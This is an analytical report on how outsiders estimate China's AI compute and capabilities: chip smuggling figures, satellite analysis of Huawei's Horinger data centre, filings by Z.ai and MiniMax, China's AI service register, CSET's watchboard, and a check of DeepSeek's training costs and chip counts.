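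The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so could be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

The analysts then have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent was detected, most likely around 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

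The other calculation starts with sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers have to be visible enough for customers to find them. New York Times reporters found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

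The two calculations roughly agree, which is reassuring. Agreement with earlier estimates is weaker evidence. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. The analyst Aqib Zakaria started from that figure for his later estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's vendor calculation also draws on CNAS, so an error in the CNAS estimate could affect all three.

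Customs records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted chips was almost certainly too low.

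According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that there is no evidence of diversion and that the servers, which weigh nearly two tons, are easy to track. The Supermicro indictment and Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed make that position hard to defend. Quartz also mentions Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in western China, which are evidence of demand but not that the chips arrived.

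### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

These numbers exclude chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. Companies sometimes fly the data there instead. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. It says Malaysia's government was checking the story.

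American cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents of computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, of the capacity American laboratories don't rent, between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents could be going to Chinese customers. The low figure is about as large as the median estimate of all smuggling, and the high one is several times China's domestic total.

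Cloud companies could narrow this range, since they know who pays them, but they don't publish the figures. When Epoch AI published its smuggling study in April 2026, US rules generally allowed such rentals, so customers had little reason to hide from American regulators. The US government has since tightened the rules.

Rental also complicates comparisons between countries. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The figure for China includes Chinese-made chips but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

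### From a satellite image to a number of chips

The other method starts with individual data centres. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and earlier research, then buys satellite images of them. A large AI data centre usually has rows of cooling machines with fans on top, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse may be just as large but lacks the cooling machines. In China, operators often put the substation inside a building, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out.

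Cooling gives the best measure of size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI has worked out how a machine's cooling capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers and their network. The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. If nobody has disclosed the number of chips, a second step estimates it:

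number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

These two overheads cover everything else that draws power, from ordinary processors to network switches.

The method can work very well, but it can also fail badly. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the same model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was impossible for a building of that size.

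### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei is building a large data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks it using seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and local government announcements. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The table gives the running total for the site as each building opens.

| Building | In operation from | IT power of the site (MW) | H100-equivalents at the site |
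|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 87 | 41,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 170 | 81,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | 216 | 104,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (forecast) | 351 | 141,000 |

Analysts use small details to judge whether a building is fully working. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible above the towers, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully working. Epoch AI counted it in May, after its analysts saw cars parked outside and coloured streaks on some of the fans, which suggested that the blades were turning.

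The images don't show what is inside. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and lowers its total because operators in the Horinger area reportedly fill only about 76 per cent of their racks. Building 6, for example, can reportedly hold 100,000 of the upcoming 950DT chips, or 50,000 H100-equivalents at half an H100 each. At 76 per cent occupancy, that falls to 38,000, close to the 37,000 that Epoch AI adds for the building. If the racks were full, Epoch AI's estimate would be about a quarter too low.

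The type of chip matters just as much. Horinger's 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 300 MW and 200,000 chips for xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, the world's leading system in March 2025. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip. An analyst who wrongly applied the Colossus ratio to Horinger would get 113,000 chips.

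### How large an error, and how large a model?

Based on the specifications of cooling equipment, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how operators run the machines. In practice, Epoch AI's predictions have been closer than that. Where it had another figure to compare with, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, and it expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be accurate to within a factor of 1.4. But it tuned the model on some of the same reference data, and most of its sites are American, so the error in China could be larger. The table therefore uses the full factor of two throughout the calculation, keeping the chip type and occupancy fixed.

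| | If true capacity is half | Central estimate | If true capacity is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (MW) | 85 | 170 | 340 |
| H100-equivalents | 40,500 | 81,000 | 162,000 |
| Share of the largest US site | 3.5% | 7% | 14% |
| FLOP in a 90-day run | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States and the world. Even if Horinger were twice as large as estimated, Colossus 2 would still be about seven times as large.

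The last row of the table comes from this calculation, where 7.776 × 10^6 is the number of seconds in 90 days:

81,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × (7.776 × 10^6) × 0.30 ≈ 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate assumes that all three open buildings work continuously on a single training run for 90 days. It also assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout; using 16-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the result. The factor of 0.30 assumes that the chips average 30 per cent of their rated speed, which satellite images cannot show. At 20 per cent the central result would be 2.5 × 10^26, and at 40 per cent 5.0 × 10^26. Together with the possible error in the cooling model, this gives a range from 1.2 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27, a factor of eight.

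Luong's figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26, falls inside that range. Even the bottom of the range is about eight times Luong's figure for Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship of 2025. So if Huawei gave the whole site to one developer and the chips worked well together, that developer could train a model with far more compute than Qwen3-Max. Getting the chips to work well together may be hard, because the three buildings stand in two separate zones and training at this scale needs very fast connections between chips.

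### How much of the world the images cover

In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, reportedly only three of them in China, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. By December Epoch AI put its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Small sites are the most likely to be missed, and together they could hold a lot of compute. Some large sites are also hard to measure, such as those built to Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

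Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) also treated Chinese figures as lower bounds when they used Epoch AI's records to compare countries' AI computing clusters. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

The smuggling study suggests how much is missing. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and Horinger's 81,000 would be 4 per cent of it. Chip counts are therefore the better guide to China's total compute, while images better show whether anyone has brought enough chips together in one place for a very large training run.

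### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what images can add to a company's account. Its author, a trained image analyst, compared public images with announcements and permits for two sites, Khazna's data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus.

Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures at its Ajman centre were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations. The steel frame seems to have been nearing completion only around August, although Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised that the centre would be running by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

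The useful evidence at Colossus was the number of gas turbines. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The spring photographs came from a specially commissioned flight over Memphis. No outside group could easily arrange such a flight over Inner Mongolia, but the author thinks a good satellite image would have worked just as well.

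The two sites show that companies' announcements can be wrong, but they are too few to measure how often image analysts are wrong. Neither site is in China, and analysts already knew where both were. According to the study, finding an unknown data centre from images alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too ordinary.

### Why official totals and company claims don't fit

China publishes its own figures for computing power in exaflops (EFLOPS), units of 10^18 operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the total given at a 2025 conference was 788 EFLOPS as of June. The research firm IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of that year.

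The 788 EFLOPS figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, so it would equal roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic would give 400,000, because an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes an older national target of 300 EFLOPS in 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. No single factor converts between the two figures, because the ratio of 32-bit to 16-bit speed differs from chip to chip, so comparing them directly could mislead a reader into thinking China had reached more than twice its target.

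Even the converted 800,000 is well below the 2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for six months later. Both numbers could be right, because China acquired more chips in those six months and owners of smuggled chips have reason not to report them. The official total may also cover different kinds of computer, so it can't confirm or refute the outside estimate.

Power figures from companies are also hard to compare, because they often cover a whole site, including cooling. Z.ai's data centre has a reported power of 1 GW, about six times the 170 MW at Horinger, but the Horinger figure covers only IT equipment. If Z.ai's figure covers the whole site, about 710 MW would be available for computers, using the ratio of 1.4 between site power and IT power that Epoch AI applies to most operators. At Horinger's power per chip, that is about 340,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 480,000 if the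 whole gigawatt went to computers. Both estimates would be far too high if the gigawatt describes the finished site and only part of it is running.

A claim is easier to use when it names the chip. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. These would come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the same as Horinger has today.

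### Whose work is running?

Epoch AI lists Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger. Huawei could use them itself or rent them to other companies, and an image of the roof would look the same either way. The same problem exists in the United States, where laboratories rent capacity from cloud companies and Epoch AI often can't learn who uses a particular site or how much of it they use.

An image also cannot show whether the chips are training a model. Turning fans mean that something inside is producing heat, but chips produce heat whether they are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Heat-sensing satellites may eventually give a better idea of how heavily a building's equipment is being used. One launched in March 2026 can pick out details 3.5 metres across, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study, but its heat readings still would not show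 what the chips are being used for.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Horinger estimate suggests they were too pessimistic about power. Their argument about chip type still holds, because Epoch AI had to infer the type from other sources.

Outsiders also often can't tell from a published model which chips were used to produce it. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* reports that at least 40 per cent of top models come with no indication of the hardware used. Z.ai was the only notable laboratory whose published training documents recorded the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. To connect the chips at Horinger with a particular model, an outsider would need a contract, a technical report that names the site, or someone who worked there.

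## What do filings, research papers and people's careers reveal?

Chinese institutions publish many documents that link AI models to the money, hardware and people behind them. Companies file with regulators and stock exchanges, public bodies advertise what they want to buy, and scientists list their employers on their papers. Almost nobody writes these documents for foreign analysts, so it helps to ask who required each one and why.

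### The register of AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, opened a portal for filing recommendation algorithms in August 2022. In July 2023 it added a review of public chatbots and the models behind them, which MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as licensing in all but name. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), explains that a company launching a chatbot now has to file the algorithm with the central regulator and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office.

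The CAC publishes the results, so outsiders can follow the market's growth. The register held 64 generative AI services in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) mentions DeepSeek among those that had filed by March 2025. The total was 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

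Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026) reports 796 services for February 2026, plus 481 applications that run on a model someone else has already filed. Every live product must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, so an outsider can often learn whose model a Chinese app uses from the app itself.

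The register reveals much less about the frontier. Most of the 796 services come from companies that could not train a leading model, and the public list includes no compute figures. Filing is required only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from a company that sells threat intelligence, points out that the rules slow down only developers who want a public product. A laboratory could train the best model in China and use it in-house without filing anything.

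### What listed companies tell investors

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their accounts are probably the best public record of what a Chinese frontier developer spends.

| | Z.ai, 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $79 million |
| Loss as reported | 4,718 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan | $1,872 million |
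| Adjusted loss | 3,182 million yuan | 1,964 million yuan | $251 million |

The adjusted loss leaves out share awards to staff, the cost of listing, and paper losses on special shares that early investors held. MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but adding revenue to the adjusted loss in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives roughly $330 million for everything the company spent that year, from salaries to chips. The reported loss is therefore far larger than its computing budget could have been.

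Neither company's headline figures list training compute separately, but an outsider can estimate Z.ai's spending on it fairly closely. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* puts research and development at 2,131 million yuan and the total pay of its 981 employees at 482 million. Even if every employee worked in research, about 1,650 million yuan (roughly $245 million) of the research spending went to things other than pay, probably mostly rented computing. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that fees to outside suppliers of computing power were one of the main reasons research costs rose in 2025.

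Assuming Z.ai paid $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, $245 million would rent about 28,000 of them continuously for six months. At $4 an hour, it would rent about 14,000. The estimate is crude, but unlike one based on parameters and tokens, it includes failed runs and small experiments.

A company's accounts can also help check its other claims. Z.ai says that it runs finished models on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Huawei's expected revenue of $12 billion from about 1.5 million AI chips works out at $8,000 a chip, so a cluster of that size would cost something like $800 million. The *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under Z.ai's earlier legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, gives the company's capital spending for 2024 and 2025. Adding the first half of 2026 brings the total to about 930 million yuan, or less than $140 million,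 and most of the 2026 spending went on buying another company and its property. Z.ai must therefore be renting nearly all of those chips.

The gigawatt data centre that press reports attribute to Z.ai also looks doubtful, because the company had no outstanding capital commitments at the end of June 2026. Either somebody else is paying for the site or Z.ai agreed to it later.

Investors sometimes get technical details as well. The interim results give GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3, 18 billion active parameters and a training corpus of about 30 trillion tokens. If Z.ai went through the corpus once, the main training run took:

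6 × (18 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is very close to the estimate for Kimi K2. Z.ai also discloses that GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, and differs only in a month of additional training on long tasks. This suggests that parameter count is becoming a worse guide to how good a model is.

The accounts also show revenue by type of customer. In 2025 about 74 per cent of Z.ai's revenue came from organisations that installed its models on their own machines. That share fell to 13.5 per cent in the first half of 2026, because sales of access over the internet had grown 28-fold in a year.

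Hong Kong also requires listed companies to disclose regular business with connected parties. MiniMax has agreed to buy cloud services from Alibaba until the end of 2028, according to *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Alibaba is an investor in MiniMax, a customer, and a competitor through Qwen. In *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), MiniMax asks shareholders to raise the limit on sales to Alibaba in 2026 from $0.65 million to $7.5 million. Actual sales in the first half of the year were only about $0.5 million, so the new limit is better read as what MiniMax hopes to sell than as a forecast. A cloud contract is a useful lead for tracing compute, but a yearly total doesn't show which chips the company rents or which country they are in.

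The financial accounts in company filings are more trustworthy than the commentary around them. Z.ai tells investors that its GLM-5.3 model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, but outside testers judged it to be months behind on cyber tasks. Z.ai's interim figures, however, are unaudited.

More such documents may be coming. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Z.ai plans a second listing and that MiniMax is considering one. DeepSeek has no listed shares, so people who study it have had to rely on limited evidence, such as leaked remarks by its founder.

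### Tenders, grants and job advertisements

Public bodies in China, including the armed forces, advertise many of their purchases. A notice typically names the buyer and describes the goods, and a later one may name the winning supplier. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 350 contracts for AI equipment that the military and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, a useful finding for anyone drafting sanctions. But the buyers don't advertise their most secret purchases, and a contract for drone software doesn't show who can train a frontier model.

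Research grants offer similar evidence. For *China's Advanced AI Research*, also from CSET, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected records of grants by China's main science foundation for projects that link AI with the study of the brain. The average grant in 2018 was about $118,000, excluding two outliers of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, which both went to professors at the same university in Wuhan. The researchers first dismissed this as an anomaly, but later decided that it had been an early sign of Wuhan's rise as an AI centre. They may be reading too much into the grants, since both paid for mapping and imaging brains.

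Job advertisements can reveal plans before there is a product. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips for smart cars, opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley in 2018 and told applicants in its job advertisements that the mission was to build AGI. The advertisements were evidence of ambition, but Horizon is not among the leading AI developers in 2026. Job advertisements are also marketing, and a grand mission attracts better applicants.

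### Where people trained and where they went

Scientists usually publish their own career histories, because a good one helps them get their next job. Researchers who study AI talent typically choose a leading conference and look up where each person who published a paper there got their first degree, where they did their doctorate and where they work now.

Career histories show how ideas and habits reached Chinese laboratories. According to Recorded Future, Tsinghua University staff and graduates founded Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and Baichuan. In 2022 the AI research institute of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, had a director from IBM and a deputy from Microsoft. The director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which planned to hire a thousand researchers, had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles.

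A career history shows what someone knows how to do, but not necessarily what they are doing now. It reveals least about young engineers who joined a company straight from university and have published little. A foreign colleague could once meet them at a conference and ask about their work, but limits on researchers' travel make such meetings rarer.

### CSET's watchboard

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues tried to combine all these sources in one system, which they called a watchboard. It was meant to give early warning of Chinese progress towards "general" AI, meaning broadly capable software that can cope with new situations. They wanted to warn of unsafe projects and of a sudden Chinese advantage, but also to prevent panic like that over the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

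The team started with a list of 30 Chinese organisations, ten for each of three routes to general AI: ordinary machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They added speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and researchers who had published relevant papers in Chinese journals. They put these people and organisations into a database that analysts could use to map who worked with whom.

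The warning part used lists of indicators and keywords. The indicators ranged from obvious ones, such as bigger budgets or new concentrations of computing power, to subtler ones, such as suspicious purchases by the security ministries or a well-known researcher who suddenly stopped publishing. The team turned the indicators into search terms in Chinese and English and planned to keep between 100 and 200 of them. Software periodically searched for the terms in the database, a large collection of scientific papers, news feeds and the open web. A match produced an alert, and a person who read Chinese decided whether it mattered.

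In 2021, Hannas and colleagues looked again at Xiamen University, which an earlier survey of the world's AGI projects had removed from its list. They found a revived AI institute with an unusual number of permanent posts and 93 papers co-written with people at Tencent. They found no major AGI programme there, only ample signs that the university was moving back in that direction.

In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened in Wuhan, and Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "general AI" platform there. The team missed both at the time, although neither was secret.

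A worse problem, visible four years later, is that most of the companies that came to lead Chinese AI were not on the list of 30. DeepSeek did not exist yet, but Z.ai was founded in 2019. The published keywords include "mind uploading" and "brain transplant" but no term for large language models, which came to dominate the field a few months later. The report itself does discuss several large language models, including Wudao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Z.ai now tells its investors that its work goes back to the Wudao series, so an analyst who had followed the people behind Wudao might have found Z.ai early.

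Hannas and colleagues knew that they were guessing which route would matter, and some of them are still watching the less fashionable ones. CSET's *Peer Watch* lists their December 2025 report on "embodied" AI (AI in robots and drones). A watchboard that follows only what everyone already considers important would provide little warning. But a wrong guess is a serious problem when the staff is small. Hannas and colleagues asked for a team of eleven, and estimated that China's own network for monitoring foreign technology has 100,000 people.

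### Published safety practices

Developers also publish descriptions of how they handle risk, and Z.ai's interim results include several pages of them. The company says that before it publishes a model's weights, outside security teams attack the model and assess its most dangerous abilities, and that people, not the model, make the final judgement on risk. The passage does not name the teams.

Z.ai says it reserves the most sensitive hacking abilities for verified security researchers, but it also published the weights of GLM-5.3, and anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards fairly cheaply. The restriction can therefore limit only people who use Z.ai's own service.

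Z.ai's reports of security flaws are easier to check. The company says that its models and partner teams had found 2,436 flaws in other people's software by the end of June 2026. For flaws that nobody has fixed yet, it publishes only a hash, a short code calculated from the report. When Z.ai later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company had the same text when it published the hash. The makers of the software can say whether the flaw was real, but neither check shows how Z.ai guards its model weights.

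Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reviews what developers across the Chinese industry publish. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, also issued a framework for managing frontier risks. Such reviews are good for finding out which companies have a safety policy and what it commits them to. But a reviewer who relies on publications will rate a company whose engineers ignore its well-written policy above one that tests carefully but publishes nothing. To tell the two apart, the reviewer would need to see test logs or talk to the staff who ran the tests.

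### Databases that foreigners can no longer open

Much of this work depends on Chinese databases, and foreigners can see less of them than they could when CSET built its watchboard. CNKI, the most important one for science, holds most Chinese academic journals. In April 2023 it suspended many foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, foreign users of Wind, a Chinese financial data service, reported losing access to some company records.

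Dissertations are a particular loss, because students tend to describe their equipment and methods at more length than a journal would allow. Leading AI researchers in China still post their best-known papers in English on open sites, so the restrictions do the most harm to research on provincial institutes and work for the state, which outsiders already knew least about. The restrictions also make old studies hard to repeat. An analyst abroad rerunning CSET's searches today might find fewer papers and could not easily tell whether the research had stopped or was no longer accessible from abroad.

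### Why counting papers and patents misleads

Even with full access, a count of papers can mislead. Hannas and colleagues ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers they published in CNKI's journals in 2020. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came first with 1,316. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second with 1,249, which surprised the researchers. The top 20 included North China Electric Power University but no companies.

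A count of papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, looks quite different. Tsinghua led the Chinese institutions with 643 between 2021 and 2024, according to Recorded Future, and Huawei and Tencent were sixth and seventh. This count measures quality better, but still favours large institutions with many researchers who are free to publish. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a CSET study based on reading papers as well as counting them, found that most papers from 2018 to 2022 dealt with routine applications, though a significant number concerned technologies that might lead to general AI.

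Patents reveal even less about frontier development. Recorded Future treats them as a measure of how widely an economy uses AI, and by that measure China leads in many industries. A bank's patent on using a chatbot to sort loan applications would count towards this measure. A developer with a better training method may prefer not to patent it, because the application would have to explain it to competitors.

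What people disclose in these documents depends on who will read them. University scientists publish because their careers depend on it, while company engineers may need permission. If a laboratory decided to keep its best work secret, it would fall in publication rankings even though monitoring it had become more important.

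## How well did outside estimates of DeepSeek hold up?

DeepSeek offers a rare chance to test these methods because outsiders estimated its abilities, costs, chips and aims, and some of the answers later appeared in the company's own papers and in a leak. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. For its first three years, it had no outside investors to keep informed.

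### What outsiders could have known by December 2024

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the American export controls. Liang disclosed the number to the Chinese business site 36Kr in May 2023, the month he launched DeepSeek to pursue AGI, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liang Wenfeng*.

People who heard Liang describe his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster dismissed it. "We didn't take him seriously," one of his business partners told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The partner had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

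In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model, which used a new method to cut the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by about 93 per cent. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* explains that savings like this made the company's models so cheap to run that they set off a price war among Chinese developers. The article, written when only a preview of the reasoning model R1 existed, translated a long interview with Liang from July 2024. It called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and repeated a guess by Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

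DeepSeek published its V3 model in late December 2024, with a cost figure that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a "joke of a budget" (Fortune, 2026). Share prices hardly moved until 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value that day, according to *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026).

Little of the technical information was new that day. But DeepSeek's free chatbot had become very popular, and investors had connected it with V3's low cost and concluded that AI would need far fewer chips. A day earlier, dozens of Chinese researchers and investors had met privately and concluded that demand for computing power remained strong and that no company had enough of it. ChinaTalk translated their discussion.

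The surprise for governments concerned export controls. The US had banned sales of the H100 to China in 2022, but Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 for another year. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, and its only disadvantage is slower connections to other chips. Patel and colleagues think the year's delay is the main reason DeepSeek could build such a large cluster.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

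DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the number of hours its chips ran and multiplies it by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, does the same for the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
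| V3, later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Outsiders can check whether V3's hours are plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

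6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, this comes to about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is a sixth of the H800's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or a third of its speed in 16-bit. Chips often achieve this in large training runs, so the claim doesn't require a hidden cluster. (It also suggests that the 30 per cent assumed for Huawei's Horinger site may be generous. At V3's rate, the central estimate there would fall from 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP to about 2.0 × 10^26.)

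The $5.6 million figure leaves out most of what it costs to run a laboratory, including salaries and the purchase of the chips. The V3 report itself excludes earlier research and experiments, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes, so DeepSeek can't fairly be blamed for readers who took the figure as the price of catching up with OpenAI. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion and running them another $944 million.

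A fairer comparison is with other companies' training runs. Patel and colleagues estimate that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars, and that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. V3 came out seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model it was most often compared with, so on that trend it should have needed less than half the compute. V3 was still cheap to train, but its cost was much less surprising than the headlines suggested.

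The original R1 paper did not mention compute. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left the figure out because it would show that the company had more chips than its story suggested. The *Nature* paper gives a figure for R1 that is only about 5 per cent of V3's, which is some evidence against this argument, though the figure comes from DeepSeek and covers only the stages in the table, not every experiment.

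DeepSeek also acknowledged in the *Nature* paper that it had A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments with smaller models. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but said the web pages in V3's training data contained some.

### Which chip counts can be true together?

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The claim spread widely, in headlines such as Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. Patel and colleagues corrected it within days. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of different types, including about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. They thought most of the rest were much slower H20s, some of which may still have been on order.

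| Number | Who gave it, and when | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | Liang, May 2023 | Chips that High-Flyer bought before the controls |
| 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Chips used to train V3 |
| 50,000 H100s | Wang, January 2025 | Total stock |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips | Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | Chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer |
| 512 H800s | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Chips used for R1's final training |
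| About 20,000 "H-equivalents" | Liang, May 2026, in the leaked transcript | Total computing power |

DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s while it and High-Flyer owned 10,000 of them, plus the older A100s and other Hopper chips. Much of the argument in early 2025 was between people who quoted the number of chips used in one run and people who quoted the total stock. Only Wang's claim conflicts with the others. If only 10,000 of the chips were H100s, his figure was five times too high.

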